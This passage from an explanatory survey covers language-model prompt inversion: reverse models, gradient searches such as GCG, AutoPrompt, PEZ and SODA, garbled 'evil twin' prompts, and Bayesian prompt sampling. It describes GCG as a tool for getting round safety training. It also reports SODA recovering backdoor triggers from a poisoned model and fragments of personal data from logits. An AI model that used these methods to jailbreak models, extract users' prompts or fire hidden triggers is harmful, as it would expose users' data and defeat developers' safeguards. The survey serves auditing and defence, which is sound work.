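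BLEU and ROUGE-L are safer for comparing the methods, but they rank them differently. PTP had a much higher BLEU than the best version of output2prompt (63.1 against 40.6) but a slightly lower ROUGE-L (67.0 against 69.9). PTP's scores cluster near the top of the scale, with a smaller group of low ones, so many of its recoveries were close to perfect. In one example, it recovered word for word a request for steps to advertise the Semilac brand on Pinterest, but added a second question after it that the user had not asked. Because PTP writes backward, it generated the extra question before the real one.

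The inverse model built for Qwen transferred poorly to GPT-4o. In one example, the original prompt asked how to reach out to competitors to find their pricing strategies. Given Qwen's answer, one of PTP's seven samples matched the prompt exactly. Given GPT-4o's answer, PTP produced a question about future pricing trends and ways to increase market share. Suhail and colleagues call this semantically aligned, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know what the user had asked.

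### Running the recovered prompts

Suhail and colleagues also gave the recovered prompts to Qwen and compared its new answers with the original ones. This is closer to a test of weak inversion, although it measures how similar the answers are, not the probability of the original answer. Qwen's answers to PTP's prompts had a BLEU of 64.9, compared with 33.6 for prompts from the best version of output2prompt.

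They conclude that even inexact prompts lead to very similar answers. The average is weak evidence for this, because a prompt recovered exactly will tend to reproduce its answer. One of their examples suggests the opposite. The original prompt was about whether it was appropriate to coordinate prices with competitors. The recovered one was about "double-crossing a new venture with a supplier", and Qwen gave advice on diversifying suppliers.

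### How much comes from the fine-tuning prompts?

Suhail and colleagues say that PTP learns to invert the target from the sampled text and that fine-tuning mostly improves the format. Their experiments with different training data partly test these claims. All scores below are from the same ShareGPT test.

| Method | Training data | BLEU of prompts | BLEU of new answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PTP | Qwen's text, then 400 ShareGPT prompts | 63.1 | 64.9 |
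| PTP | Qwen's text, then 30,000 general instructions | 25.8 | 13.3 |
| Output2prompt | 30,000 general instructions, then 400 ShareGPT prompts | 40.6 | 33.6 |
| Output2prompt | 400 ShareGPT prompts | 33.5 | 24.8 |

Changing the fine-tuning prompts cut PTP's BLEU by more than half, even though the new set was 75 times as large. This drop is hard to reconcile with the idea that fine-tuning affects only the format. The new answers also became less similar to the original answers than the recovered prompts were to the original prompts, so inexact prompts did not reliably reproduce the answers.

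Output2prompt, in the last row, starts from T5, which has learned ordinary English but nothing about Qwen. With the same 400 prompts and Qwen's answers to them, it reached just over half of PTP's BLEU.

But familiarity with ShareGPT prompts can't fully explain PTP's score, which fell from 63.1 to 17 when the answers came from Llama 2 instead of Qwen. The inverse model must therefore have relied on features of Qwen's answers, which it could have learned from the sampled text or from the 400 answers used in fine-tuning. Llama's different vocabulary may account for part of the drop.

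Suhail and colleagues defend the sampling stage by showing that an inverse model trained on the 400 prompts alone fails. This is unsurprising, since a model that starts from random weights cannot learn English from 400 prompts. They did not run a more informative test, which would train the same inverse model on ordinary reversed text and then fine-tune it on the same 400 prompts and answers. If that worked as well as PTP, the sampled text would have taught the inverse model about language in general and little about Qwen in particular.

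### Reading the input from gradients

Gabrielli, Sestito and Masi (2025), in *Inverse Language Modeling towards Robust and Grounded LLMs*, train a single model to work in both directions without reversing any tokens. The model first predicts the next tokens as usual. The researchers then compute the gradient *g*ᵢ of the loss with respect to each input token's embedding *e*ᵢ. Moving the embedding against the gradient should make the following text more probable, so the result may point to the token that belongs there. The model's final matrix *W* converts it into a score for every token:

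scores = *W* × LayerNorm(*e*ᵢ − *g*ᵢ)

LayerNorm rescales the numbers to a standard range. Training adds a penalty when these scores favour the wrong input token. To invert a text, the researchers put a placeholder before it, compute the gradient there, predict the missing token and repeat.

Gabrielli and colleagues tried this on a three-layer model with a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, trained on simple children's stories. The best of six variants recovered missing openings with a token F1 of 21.2, compared with 19.7 for a model trained in the usual way. The other five variants scored lower than the usual model. The best variant put the right token in the right position 2.5% of the time, compared with 2.4% for the usual model.

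The best variant may have gained so little because of its design. During training, the calculation includes *e*ᵢ, the embedding of the token that the model is learning to predict. The model uses the same vectors for its embeddings and for *W*, so *e*ᵢ may be enough to identify the token without the gradient. During inversion the token is unknown, and the researchers have to replace its embedding with a guess based on the following token.

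The training had a larger effect on resistance to attack. GCG succeeded against the ordinary model 95.9% of the time and against the best inverter 82.8% of the time. Another variant cut the success rate to 0.8%, a result that Gabrielli and colleagues reproduced but could not fully explain. GCG depends on gradients, and this training changes them directly, so the variant might still be vulnerable to attacks that don't use them.

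## How does gradient-based search find a prompt for a chosen output?

Output-conditioned search starts from an arbitrary prompt and keeps changing it until the target model produces the chosen output. Unlike trained inverters and reverse language models, it needs no training. The searches in this section use gradients to decide what to change, so they need the model's weights.

Nando Tezoh and colleagues write the task as a minimization. For an output *y* and a prompt of *n* tokens from the vocabulary *V*, find the prompt *x′* with the lowest loss:

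minimize *L*(*x′*) = −log P(*y* | *x′*) over all *x′* in *V*ⁿ

The loss is zero when a prompt makes the chosen output certain, and it rises as the output becomes less likely. There are |*V*|ⁿ possible prompts of *n* tokens, where |*V*| is the vocabulary size. With GPT-2's vocabulary, that is 2.5 billion two-token prompts.

A gradient shows how the loss changes when a number changes slightly. A token can't change slightly, since there is nothing between "cat" and "dog", but the model converts each token into an embedding, and the loss changes smoothly with the embedding. Some methods use the gradient to estimate how the loss would change if one token replaced another. Others adjust the embeddings freely and round them to real tokens later.

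### Estimating the effect of a swap

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used such estimates to fool a program that sorted news stories by topic. The program classified a story about the South African township of Soweto as world news with 57% confidence. After "mood" was changed to "mooP", it classified the story as science and technology with 95% confidence. HotFlip estimates the effect of every possible one-letter change from one forward pass, which computes the loss, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient. Finding the best change by trial and error would require running the program once for each possible change.

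The same estimate works for tokens. Let *e*ₐ be the embedding of the current token *a*, and let *g* be the gradient of the loss with respect to that embedding. Close to *e*ₐ, the loss is approximately a straight-line function of the embedding *e*:

*L*(*e*) ≈ *L*(*e*ₐ) + (*e* − *e*ₐ) · *g*

Substituting the embedding of another token *b* gives the estimated effect of the swap:

*L*(*b*) − *L*(*a*) ≈ (*e*_b − *e*ₐ) · *g*

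A prompt search looks for the replacement with the most negative value. The term *e*ₐ · *g* is the same for every replacement, so multiplying the matrix of all embeddings by *g* is enough to rank the whole vocabulary.

In an invented example of one step, the vocabulary is "hot", "cold" and "tea", and each embedding has two numbers. The embedding of "hot" is (1, 0) and that of "cold" is (0, 1). The chosen output is "tea" and the current prompt is "cold cold". After this prompt, the model gives "tea" a probability of 0.10, so the loss is −ln 0.10 = 2.30. The gradient of the loss at the second position is (−1, 0.5). Replacing the second "cold" with "hot" would therefore change the loss by an estimated (1 − 0) × (−1) + (0 − 1) × 0.5 = −1.5.

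| Second token | Embedding | Estimated change | Estimated loss | Actual probability of "tea" | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cold (no swap) | (0, 1) | 0 | 2.30 | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| hot | (1, 0) | −1.5 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| tea | (2, 1) | −2.0 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 3.00 |

The estimate ranks "tea" first, but running the model shows that this swap increases the loss. A search that checks both candidates will choose "cold hot", then compute a new gradient and repeat. The estimate is less accurate for "tea" because its embedding is further from that of "cold", and a slope measured at one point is less reliable further away. For this reason, the search method ARCA averages the estimate over several random starting tokens (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023, *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*).

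### AutoPrompt and greedy coordinate gradient

*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) shortlists the tokens with the best estimates for one position at a time, then checks each by running the model and keeps the best. The researchers used this method to find a few words that, added to any film review, would lead a model to fill in a blank with a positive or negative word to match the review. For the model RoBERTa, the best words were "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". With these words, RoBERTa classified 91.4% of reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% for a prompt the researchers wrote by hand.

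GCG, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023 to get round models' safety training, considers every position at each step:

1. Compute the gradient at every position, and shortlist the tokens with the best estimates for each.
2. Make several hundred copies of the prompt. In each copy, replace the token at one random position with a random token from that position's shortlist.
3. Run all the copies through the model and keep the one with the lowest loss.
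4. Repeat until the output appears or the budget runs out.

GCG works for harmless outputs too. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) took 5,000 Wikipedia fragments and searched for a prompt of up to ten tokens to put before each one, so that the model would rank the actual next token first. They used GCG for prompts of four or more tokens and a simpler search for shorter ones. They succeeded over 97% of the time on each of three models, the largest with 40 billion parameters. When they chose target tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, the success rate for Falcon-7B was 46%. The remaining tokens may still be reachable, because the search can miss prompts that work.

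Prompts are harder to find for longer outputs. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, used GCG to look for the shortest prompt that produces a given text. They started with five random tokens, then tried again with one token fewer each time GCG succeeded and five more each time it failed. When they added the two tokens "Iron imper" to a request for a famous quote, Llama 2 7B Chat replied with the one that begins "Imperfection is beauty". For random strings of 3 to 17 tokens, they never found a prompt shorter than the string.

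Schwarzschild and colleagues also replaced GCG with a random search that uses no gradients, and it did only slightly worse. Much of GCG's success in this task therefore comes from testing many candidates rather than from using the gradient.

### Moving freely and rounding later

Embedding search treats the prompt as a list of vectors, adjusts them by gradient descent, and then replaces each one with the nearest real token's embedding. The loss can be very low before this last step and then jump, because the vectors may be far from any real token's embedding. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which this kind of rounding badly damaged prompts that had worked well before rounding.

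Rounding after every step avoids the jump, but the search can get stuck. Suppose two tokens lie at 0 and 1 on a line, and the gradient step from 0 is 0.2 towards 1. The search moves to 0.2, rounds back to 0, computes the same gradient and repeats this forever.

Wen and colleagues' method, PEZ, keeps both the rounded and unrounded versions of the prompt. It computes the gradient at the rounded prompt but applies it to the unrounded one. In the example, the unrounded position goes from 0 to 0.2, 0.4 and then 0.6, where the rounded token changes to 1. Wen and colleagues took the idea from training neural networks whose weights can have only a few values, where the same problem occurs.

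The researchers tested PEZ mainly on pictures, searching for eight-token prompts whose embeddings matched that of an image. For a picture of a campfire under the night sky, the prompt included "milkyway" and "campfire" along with some gibberish. Such a prompt is useful for generating similar pictures, but PEZ's gradients do not steer the search toward the original prompt over others that work equally well.

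### SODA, line by line

Skapars and colleagues designed their search method, Sparse One-hot Discrete Adam (SODA), for exact inversion. For each position in the prompt, SODA keeps a list of scores *z*, one for every token in the vocabulary. All scores start at zero. Each step then goes as follows:

1. **Mix the tokens.** SODA uses softmax to turn the scores at each position into weights, averages all the token embeddings with these weights and gives the model the result. At first, every position holds an equal mixture of the whole vocabulary.
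2. **Compute the gradient.** SODA measures how far the model's output is from the observed one, and computes the gradient *g* of this loss with respect to the scores.
3. **Update the scores.** SODA uses a version of Adam, a standard form of gradient descent. Adam keeps a running average *m* of the gradient and a running average *v* of its square:

   *m* ← *β*₁*m* + (1 − *β*₁)*g*,  *v* ← *β*₂*v* + (1 − *β*₂)*g*²,  *z* ← *z* − *γm* / (√*v* + *ε*)

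The constant *γ* sets the step size, and *ε* prevents division by zero.
4. **Decay.** SODA multiplies every score by a constant slightly below 1. For GPT-2 XL the constant is 0.96, so a score halves in about 17 steps once gradient updates stop reinforcing it.
5. **Check for a solution.** SODA takes the highest-scoring token at each position and runs the resulting prompt through the model. If the loss is practically zero, it stops and returns the prompt.
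6. **Reset.** At regular intervals (every 50 steps for GPT-2 XL), SODA sets *m* and *v* back to zero so it can change direction quickly. At longer intervals (every 1,500 steps), it also restarts the search by replacing the scores with small random numbers.

Standard Adam corrects *m* and *v* for starting at zero, but SODA leaves out this correction, which makes its steps larger for a while after each reset. With the settings for GPT-2 XL and a constant gradient, the twentieth step is about 2.5 times as large as it would be with the correction. Since the next reset comes after 50 steps, most of SODA's steps are unusually large.

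Skapars and colleagues explain on a conference poster that the softmax, the decay and the zero start encourage sparsity, where most of the weight at each position goes to a few tokens. A mixture dominated by one token is close to a real prompt, so little changes when SODA replaces it with the highest-scoring token.

The loss depends on what the investigator has. With only the text, SODA compares the probability of each output token *y*ᵢ with that of the model's top choice at that point:

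text loss = Σᵢ [maxₐ P(*a* | *x′*, *y*₁, …, *y*ᵢ₋₁) − P(*y*ᵢ | *x′*, *y*₁, …, *y*ᵢ₋₁)]

If the output is "Paris" and the model gives "Lyon" a probability of 0.5 and "Paris" 0.3, the loss is the difference between the two probabilities, 0.2. The loss is zero for every prompt that makes "Paris" the top choice, so all prompts that produce "Paris" under greedy decoding are equally good solutions. When the search uses logits instead, the loss is the distance between the candidate prompt's logits and the observed ones. It reaches zero only if they all match, which in practice rules out nearly every prompt except the original.

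### How often SODA recovers the exact prompt

The main test used TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on children's stories, and 10,000 prompts made of random tokens, 1,000 for each length from one to ten tokens. SODA had up to 100,000 steps per prompt and recovered 79.5% of the prompts exactly from the full logits for one output token. In the 2025 version of the paper, GCG recovered 11.8% and a trained inverter 3.9%. In the 2026 revision, which compares more methods, the second-best method recovered 19.7%. SODA recovered only 3.6% when it had 25 tokens of text and no logits.

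Random strings are a hard test for a trained inverter because they contain no patterns for it to learn. In another experiment, which used 25 tokens of text, an inverter trained on random strings recovered 0.5% of random prompts, while one trained on children's stories recovered 29.4% of prompts taken from such stories. SODA's large lead on random strings is therefore weak evidence about which method would do better on ordinary prompts without logits.

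With logits, natural text was easier for SODA as well. It recovered 87.6% of prompts taken from Reddit comments and 95.7% of those taken from children's stories like the ones the model was trained on. A penalty for low fluency raised these figures to 88.7% and 98.1%, but lowered the figure for random strings to 75.3%.

Skapars and colleagues also varied how much of the output SODA could use. The table extends the earlier results for ten-token outputs, with the same random prompts of up to three tokens and only 1,000 steps per search.

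| Logits per output token | 1 output token | 5 output tokens | 25 output tokens | 100 output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (text only) | 0.7% | 5.7% | 14.8% | 16.7% |
| Top 1 | 1.6% | 11.6% | 43.8% | 69.0% |
| Top 5 | 19.5% | 47.1% | 85.7% | 87.5% |
| Top 25 | 54.7% | 91.9% | 93.4% | 91.6% |
| Top 100 | 91.8% | 98.3% | 94.9% | 93.3% |
| All | 99.9% | 99.1% | 96.2% | 94.1% |

Using more logits per token improved recovery more than using more output tokens. Recovery was 91.8% with 100 logits from a single token, but 69.0% with one logit from each of 100 tokens. In the last row, recovery falls as the output gets longer. A longer output can't contain less information about the prompt, so the extra tokens must make the search harder, at least within 1,000 steps.

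### Longer prompts and larger models

The next table shows exact recovery from logits for five models, with settings tuned to each one.

| Model | Parameters | Vocabulary | 1 token | 2 tokens | 3 tokens | 4 tokens | 5 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 33 million | 50,257 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.4% | 98.5% |
| GPT-2 Small | 85 million | 50,257 | 99.9% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 97.3% | 93.7% |
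| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 50,257 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 98.9% | 92.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 billion | 151,936 | 99.9% | 96.2% | 93.2% | 87.2% | 67.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 billion | 151,936 | 100.0% | 99.6% | 93.8% | 74.1% | 42.4% |

Skapars and colleagues think vocabulary size predicts how hard a model is to invert better than model size does. GPT-2 XL was about as easy to invert as GPT-2 Small, despite having many times more parameters, and both were easier than either Qwen model. Tripling the vocabulary multiplies the number of possible five-token prompts by about 250. But vocabulary can't be the whole explanation, because the two Qwen models have the same vocabulary and the larger one was much harder to invert at four and five tokens.

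Longer prompts are much harder to recover, even on the smallest model, TinyStories-33M. SODA recovered nearly all prompts of up to five tokens, so its overall rate of 79.5% implies that it recovered only about 60% of prompts of six to ten tokens. The number of steps it needs grows exponentially with prompt length. The first and last tokens were the easiest to recover, and the middle ones were the hardest.

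SODA can recover some longer prompts when it searches from 100 starting points in parallel. One was the 16-token sentence "Kitty tried again and again to squeeze the tap, but still no water came". The longest example from Reddit had 13 tokens. Skapars and colleagues give these as examples and don't report a success rate for them.

### Which parts of SODA matter

To find out why SODA works, the researchers removed its components and repeated the main test:

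| Version | Exact match |
|---|---|
| Full SODA | 79.5% |
| With Adam's usual correction | 45.5% |
| Without resets | 44.2% |
| Without decay | 20.0% |
| Softmax only, without the other three changes | 23.4% |
| Plain embedding search | 24.6% |

Mixing real tokens with the softmax was no better on its own than plain embedding search. It helps because it makes the other changes possible. For example, decay pulls all scores towards zero, which returns a position to an even mixture of tokens. Pulling an embedding towards zero would not do this. Decay also seems to keep the resets and large steps under control, since removing decay alone did more harm than removing all three changes.

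Embedding search scored higher than both GCG and the revised paper's runner-up, although it is one of the simplest methods. Its settings may have been better suited to the task.

A SODA step takes two forward passes and one backward pass, so a search that uses all 100,000 steps takes 200,000 forward and 100,000 backward passes. GCG, with the settings in the revised paper, takes about 490,000 forward passes. A backward pass usually takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, so the two searches need similar amounts overall. SODA often stops much sooner, and it found every two-token prompt for TinyStories-33M within 1,000 steps. All the experiments together took 5,400 hours on graphics cards.

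### What the search assumes

SODA needs the target model's weights, which commercial developers keep secret, and the length of the prompt. When Skapars and colleagues gave it the wrong length in tests on prompts of one to five tokens, it never returned a prompt. An investigator can therefore try one length after another, although each extra token requires much more computation.

The experiments also assume greedy decoding. The text loss depends on this because it penalizes any token that was not the model's top choice. The assumption should matter less with logits, which the model computes before it picks a token.

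### Recovering personal data and backdoor triggers

Skapars and colleagues tested SODA on prompts of 15 to 25 tokens that contained invented names, passwords, card numbers and other personal details. It recovered none of the prompts exactly. Of about 20,000 tokens of personal data, SODA put 139 (0.7%) in the right place, compared with 54 for PEZ, 29 for GCG and 4 for a trained inverter. In the paper's main text, SODA's rate is 3.0%, perhaps because it is averaged over prompts, but the counts for each type of data give 0.7% overall.

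Even the figure of 139 overstates the danger, because a token is often only a fragment of a word or number. SODA recovered 15 of the 1,374 tokens in identity card numbers, but an attacker would need every token of the same number. SODA also recovered ordinary words about four times as often as personal data. Skapars and colleagues point out that an attacker with a large collection of logged logits might still occasionally succeed.

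SODA did better at finding backdoor triggers, probably because they were short. The researchers used a version of Pythia-1.4B that had been trained for a 2023 competition to produce harmful text after certain secret phrases. From the logits of that text, SODA found six of the phrases exactly, each in under 1,000 steps. Four were sets of five unrelated English words, and two were strings of letters and digits. A trained inverter would be unlikely to guess such unusual phrases.

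The six triggers are examples, so they don't show how often SODA would succeed. An auditor would need the logits the model produced when someone used the trigger. If the auditor had only a suspicious sentence, SODA would have to use the text loss and might return a different prompt that produces the same sentence.

### Testing whether an output is forged

The third application is checking claims that a company's model wrote an offensive text, since someone could fabricate the text. The company can run SODA on the text. If SODA finds a prompt, Skapars and colleagues argue, that prompt is very likely the original and the output is genuine. If SODA finds nothing, the company can use SODA's past success rate to estimate the probability that no such prompt exists.

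The first part works well with logits, but a person who publishes a screenshot usually won't have them. For prompts of up to three tokens, 49% of SODA's text-only solutions were wrong with ten tokens of text, 15% with 25, and none with 50. Longer prompts would probably produce more false solutions because there are many more candidates.

A failed search is weak evidence of forgery. Suppose a company thinks a report is equally likely to be genuine or forged, and SODA never finds a prompt for a forged one. If SODA finds 79.5% of genuine prompts, its rate for random strings with logits, a failure lowers the probability that the report is genuine from 50% to 17%. At its text-only rate of 3.6%, a failure lowers the probability only to 49%. Most real prompts are longer than ten tokens, so a failed search would usually be even weaker evidence.

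## Why are the prompts that search finds often unreadable?

Search often finds prompts that no person would write. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) took 100 sample answers to "Name two ways to aerate soil" and used a gradient-based search to look for another prompt that would produce them. The search found "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno". Vicuna 7B, an open chat model, gave much the same answers to this string as to the original. The researchers call such a string the evil twin of the readable prompt.

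### What the likelihood leaves out

A search that ignores the prior, as Nando Tezoh and colleagues point out, has no reason to prefer prompts that someone might write.

In *Was it Slander?*, Skapars and colleagues searched for a prompt that would make GPT-2 produce the sentence "Your face is ugly". The sentence had a probability of about 0.000006 after the prompt "Your face is pretty.". Their search found a jumble of English words and Japanese characters that raised the probability to 0.39, about 69,000 times as high.

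By Bayes' rule, the jumble is still a poor guess at what someone typed. The factor of 69,000 adds about 16 bits to its log probability, but a single token picked at random from GPT-2's vocabulary subtracts 15.6 bits. The jumble has more than a dozen tokens, most of them close to random, so its low prior far outweighs its high likelihood.

### How closely an evil twin matches the original

Melamed and colleagues measure the match with the KL divergence between the outputs of the two prompts. For an original prompt *x* and a candidate *x′*, it is

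KL(*x* ‖ *x′*) = average of [log P(*y* | *x*) − log P(*y* | *x′*)] over outputs *y* sampled from *x*

The first logarithm is the same for every candidate prompt, so minimizing the divergence means finding the prompt that makes the sampled outputs most likely. The researchers searched for that prompt with GCG, usually starting from GPT-4's guess.

For the soil request, the twin had a divergence of 3.7, while GPT-4's best guess, "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", had a divergence of 19.4. With natural logarithms, this means a typical answer was about 40 times less likely after the twin than after the original, and over 200 million times less likely after GPT-4's guess.

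The twin is partly understandable because it contains "aerate soil", "ways" and "két", which is Hungarian for "two". GPT-4's guess is readable, but it leaves out the number and adds a mention of a garden, so it is a slightly different request.

Across 100 instructions from Alpaca, twins had a lower divergence than GPT-4's guess 92% of the time when they started from that guess, but only 54% of the time when they started from arbitrary tokens.

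The twins also worked on other models. GPT-4 graded how faithfully each model's response answered the original prompt. Vicuna 7B, the model used in the search, earned the top grade for 71 of the 100 twins, compared with 75 for Gemini Pro, 62 for GPT-4 and 36 for Claude 3 Haiku. Words left over from GPT-4's guesses probably explain some of this transfer. In one case the search had changed nothing, so the twin was an ordinary English question.

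In another test, the search started from arbitrary tokens on Pythia models of different sizes. Twins found on the 70-million-parameter model had an average divergence of 13 on that model, but 28 on the 6.9-billion-parameter model. For twins found on the larger model, the average fell slightly, from 20 on that model to 18 on the smaller one.

### Why the search misses the original

The missing prior can't fully explain evil twins. KL divergence is never negative, and the original prompt's divergence from itself is zero. So, apart from sampling error, no gibberish string can make a large sample of the original prompt's outputs more likely than the original prompt does. Even without a prior, a perfect search would have found the original or a prompt with exactly the same effect.

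The search stops at gibberish partly because unreadable strings vastly outnumber readable ones, and many of them work fairly well. The GPT-2 example is different because it involves only one output, and gibberish can make a single output more likely than anything a person would type could.

Melamed and colleagues added a fluency penalty, −*γ* log P(*x′*), to the loss to try to make the twins more readable. (Their printed formula has a plus sign, which would reward unlikely prompts, but the prompts did become more fluent.) The rest of the loss is an average over 100 outputs, so *γ* should be 1/100 by Bayes' rule. They used 0.05, which gives the prior P(*x′*) five times as much weight.

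With the penalty, the twins had fewer strange tokens but were still partly garbled. One was a few stray letters followed by "outline between active listening and regular listening". The search without the penalty found the closer match 70% of the time.

The original prompt is fluent and has the lowest possible divergence, so a fluency penalty should not make a perfect search worse. The penalty probably hurt GCG because GCG changes one token at a time. Changing one readable sentence into another this way usually requires passing through unreadable ones, which the penalty discourages.

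### What the strings contain

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, took apart 208 ten-token prompts, each of which made Pythia-6.9B produce a chosen continuation. They deleted as many tokens as they could without changing the continuation, then tried replacing each remaining token with 10,000 common ones. They found four kinds of token:

- **Prunable tokens** have no effect on the continuation. The researchers could shorten 73% of the prompts, by an average of 2.6 tokens. The search probably leaves such tokens in because it has to fill ten places.
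- **Fillers** can't be deleted, but many unrelated tokens work equally well in their place.
- **Keywords** have only a few substitutes, often with a related meaning, such as "Iran" for "Tehran".
- **The last token** is almost impossible to delete or replace, because it has to lead naturally into the continuation.

One prompt included the word "feather" and ended in "chant collectively". Pythia continued it with ", as if they were a single bird". Changing "feather" to "bands" changed "bird" to "band" in the continuation.

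Ordinary text was similar. On average, the researchers could delete 61% of the tokens in a Wikipedia passage without changing Pythia's continuation, and the last token again mattered most. Pseudoprompts therefore seem to rely on how models process all text, not on a separate flaw.

Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, studied evil twins for 17 open models with up to 3 billion parameters, and for a small model whose tokens are whole words. Where they had the training data, they found that the twins used rarer tokens than the original prompts. They suggest that models are poorly trained on rare tokens, which may make the search more likely to pick them. A simpler explanation is that most tokens in a vocabulary are rare, so a search that ignores frequency will mostly pick rare ones.

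The same study found that a simple classifier could tell twins from natural prompts with high accuracy, using only a few of the model's activations. A company could use such a classifier to flag optimized attacks before its model answers them.

Pseudoprompts can also contain more than loose keywords. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, searched for garbled versions of short passages about invented entities. Five models that had played no part in the search then answered questions about the passages:

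| Version of the passage | Average accuracy | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 98% |
| Garbled by the search | 80% | 88% |
| Words shuffled, with exclamation marks inserted | 54% | 61% |

The search started from the shuffled version, so it restored much of the meaning that shuffling had destroyed. But the search was for strings that two other models could translate back into the original. A search for a chosen output doesn't have that requirement, so its results may carry less meaning.

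### BayesPrompt: sampling from the posterior

Nando Tezoh and colleagues tested BayesPrompt on NQ-Open, a collection of factual questions with short answers. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B to answer the questions and used this forward model for both the likelihood and the prior. They also fine-tuned a copy on reversed text to write a question from an answer.

The sampler aims to visit each prompt *x* in proportion to π(*x*) = P(*y* | *x*) × P(*x*), where *y* is the chosen answer. It works as follows:

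1. **Start.** The reverse model writes a first question from the answer.
2. **Propose an edit.** The sampler replaces one or two tokens (60% of the time), inserts one (20%) or deletes one (20%), at random positions. It draws new tokens either from the forward model, given the words before that position, or from the reverse model, given the words after it and the answer.
3. **Accept or reject.** If Q(*x′* | *x*) is the probability of proposing *x′* when the current prompt is *x*, the sampler accepts the edit with probability

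   *α* = min(1, [π(*x′*) × Q(*x* | *x′*)] / [π(*x*) × Q(*x′* | *x*)])

4. **Repeat.** After a rejection, the sampler keeps the old prompt and tries another edit.

This acceptance rule is the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. The Q terms correct for the sampler proposing some edits more often than others. Without them, tokens that the model frequently proposes would turn up too often.

The rule is simpler when the forward model proposes a single replacement token. That token's probability given the words before it appears once in the prior and once in Q, so it cancels out. The rule then multiplies how much more likely the edit makes the answer by how much better the later words of the question fit.

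Suppose the answer is "Roger Federer" and the sampler proposes changing "who won the race in tennis" to "who won the title in tennis". If the change makes the answer three times as likely and the words "in tennis" twice as likely, the ratio is 3 × 2 = 6 and the sampler always accepts. It would accept the reverse change only one time in six. Because it sometimes accepts a worse prompt, it can escape dead ends where a greedy search would get stuck.

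The sampler accepted only about 2% of edits. Nando Tezoh and colleagues think this is because it starts from good prompts, which most edits make worse. They also found that forward and reverse proposals led to similar average scores, and concluded that the sampler explores the possibilities well. But both versions started from the reverse model's questions, and with so few accepted edits, the final prompt could still depend heavily on the first one. Starting from very different questions would better test how well the sampler explores.

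### How much the starting point helps

On 371 question-answer pairs, the researchers compared BayesPrompt with three gradient-based searches: plain GCG, GCG with the prior added to its loss, and PEZ. The table compares their prompts with the original questions.

| Method | Start | Likelihood of the answer | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Random | Higher | Far lower |
| GCG | Reverse model | Higher | Better, but still far lower |
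| GCG with prior | Random | Similar | Far lower |
| GCG with prior | Reverse model | Lower | Somewhat lower |
| PEZ | Random | Similar | Far lower |
| PEZ | Reverse model | Similar | Better, but still far lower |
| BayesPrompt | Reverse model | Slightly lower | Closest to the original |

GCG with the prior produced gibberish from a random start, even though its loss rewarded fluency. When it started from the reverse model's question, it came close to BayesPrompt on both measures. The prior and a good start therefore seem to work best together, and the sampler adds only a modest improvement.

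A language model acting as judge picked BayesPrompt's question as the most plausible for 329 of the 371 answers. It picked PEZ's question 23 times, GCG's 13 times and that of GCG with the prior 6 times. This test exaggerates the sampler's advantage because only BayesPrompt started from the reverse model. The test also left out the reverse model's unedited questions, so it doesn't show how much the sampling improved them.

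### Readable prompts can still be wrong

BayesPrompt's questions often differ considerably from the originals. For the answer "Roger Federer", the original question was who had the most Wimbledon singles titles, and BayesPrompt's was "who won the world's best men's player award in 2018 tennis wikipedia page". For the date when Texas joined the United States, BayesPrompt produced "when did the t book first be around", and the model answered "around 1960". In the 13 examples that Nando Tezoh and colleagues print, only two of BayesPrompt's questions led the model to the target answer.

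Even a perfect sampler would often miss the original, because a short answer fits many sensible questions.

Making a prompt more effective doesn't necessarily bring it closer to the original either. In *Was it Slander?*, Skapars and colleagues used a genetic search from several starting points to try to recover 30 short prompts from chatbot conversations. Starting from a copy of the output, the search achieved weak inversion 99% of the time but never found the original prompt. When it started from a trained inverter's guesses, it raised weak inversion from 72% to 83% but lowered BLEU from 19 to 15.

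Skapars and colleagues found that rewarding fluency in SODA's search did little to improve exact recovery. They searched from full logits, which nearly always identify the prompt, so favoring fluent prompts added little information. Rewarding fluency should help more when the investigator has only text and many prompts fit, but they didn't test it in that setting.

### How often users would see the output

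A pseudoprompt is enough to show that a model can produce an output. How often users would see that output depends on what they type:

P(output) = Σₓ P_users(*x*) × P(output | *x*)

The sum covers every possible prompt *x*, but a string that practically nobody types adds almost nothing to it, even if that string makes the output certain. An attacker can still type the string deliberately, so a low total does not mean the model is safe from attack.

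Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, similarly point out that searches for failures show where a model fails but not how often. Their method, RareTrap, fixes a distribution of prompts and then estimates how often a behaviour, such as an extremely long answer, occurs under it. It estimates the probability of rare behaviours in stages. For example, if a tenth of prompts produce answers above one length threshold, and a tenth of those produce answers above a higher one, the probability of exceeding both is one in 100.

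RareTrap creates its prompts by picking random points in another model's embedding space and rounding them to the nearest tokens. The results allow a fair comparison between models, but Eshra and colleagues warn that the results do not estimate how often a behaviour occurs in real use. Estimating that would require a representative sample of users' prompts.

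## What has searching from outputs revealed when models are audited?

An audit by inversion starts from a bad output and searches for prompts that produce it. This is useful because an auditor usually knows what a model must not do, such as insult a customer or reveal a password, but not which prompts would make it do so. Random testing will probably miss rare behaviour. If one prompt in a million leads to it, an auditor who tries 10,000 random prompts has about a 1% chance of seeing it. Writing test prompts by hand also fails if nobody would think of the right one.

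### ARCA's joint search

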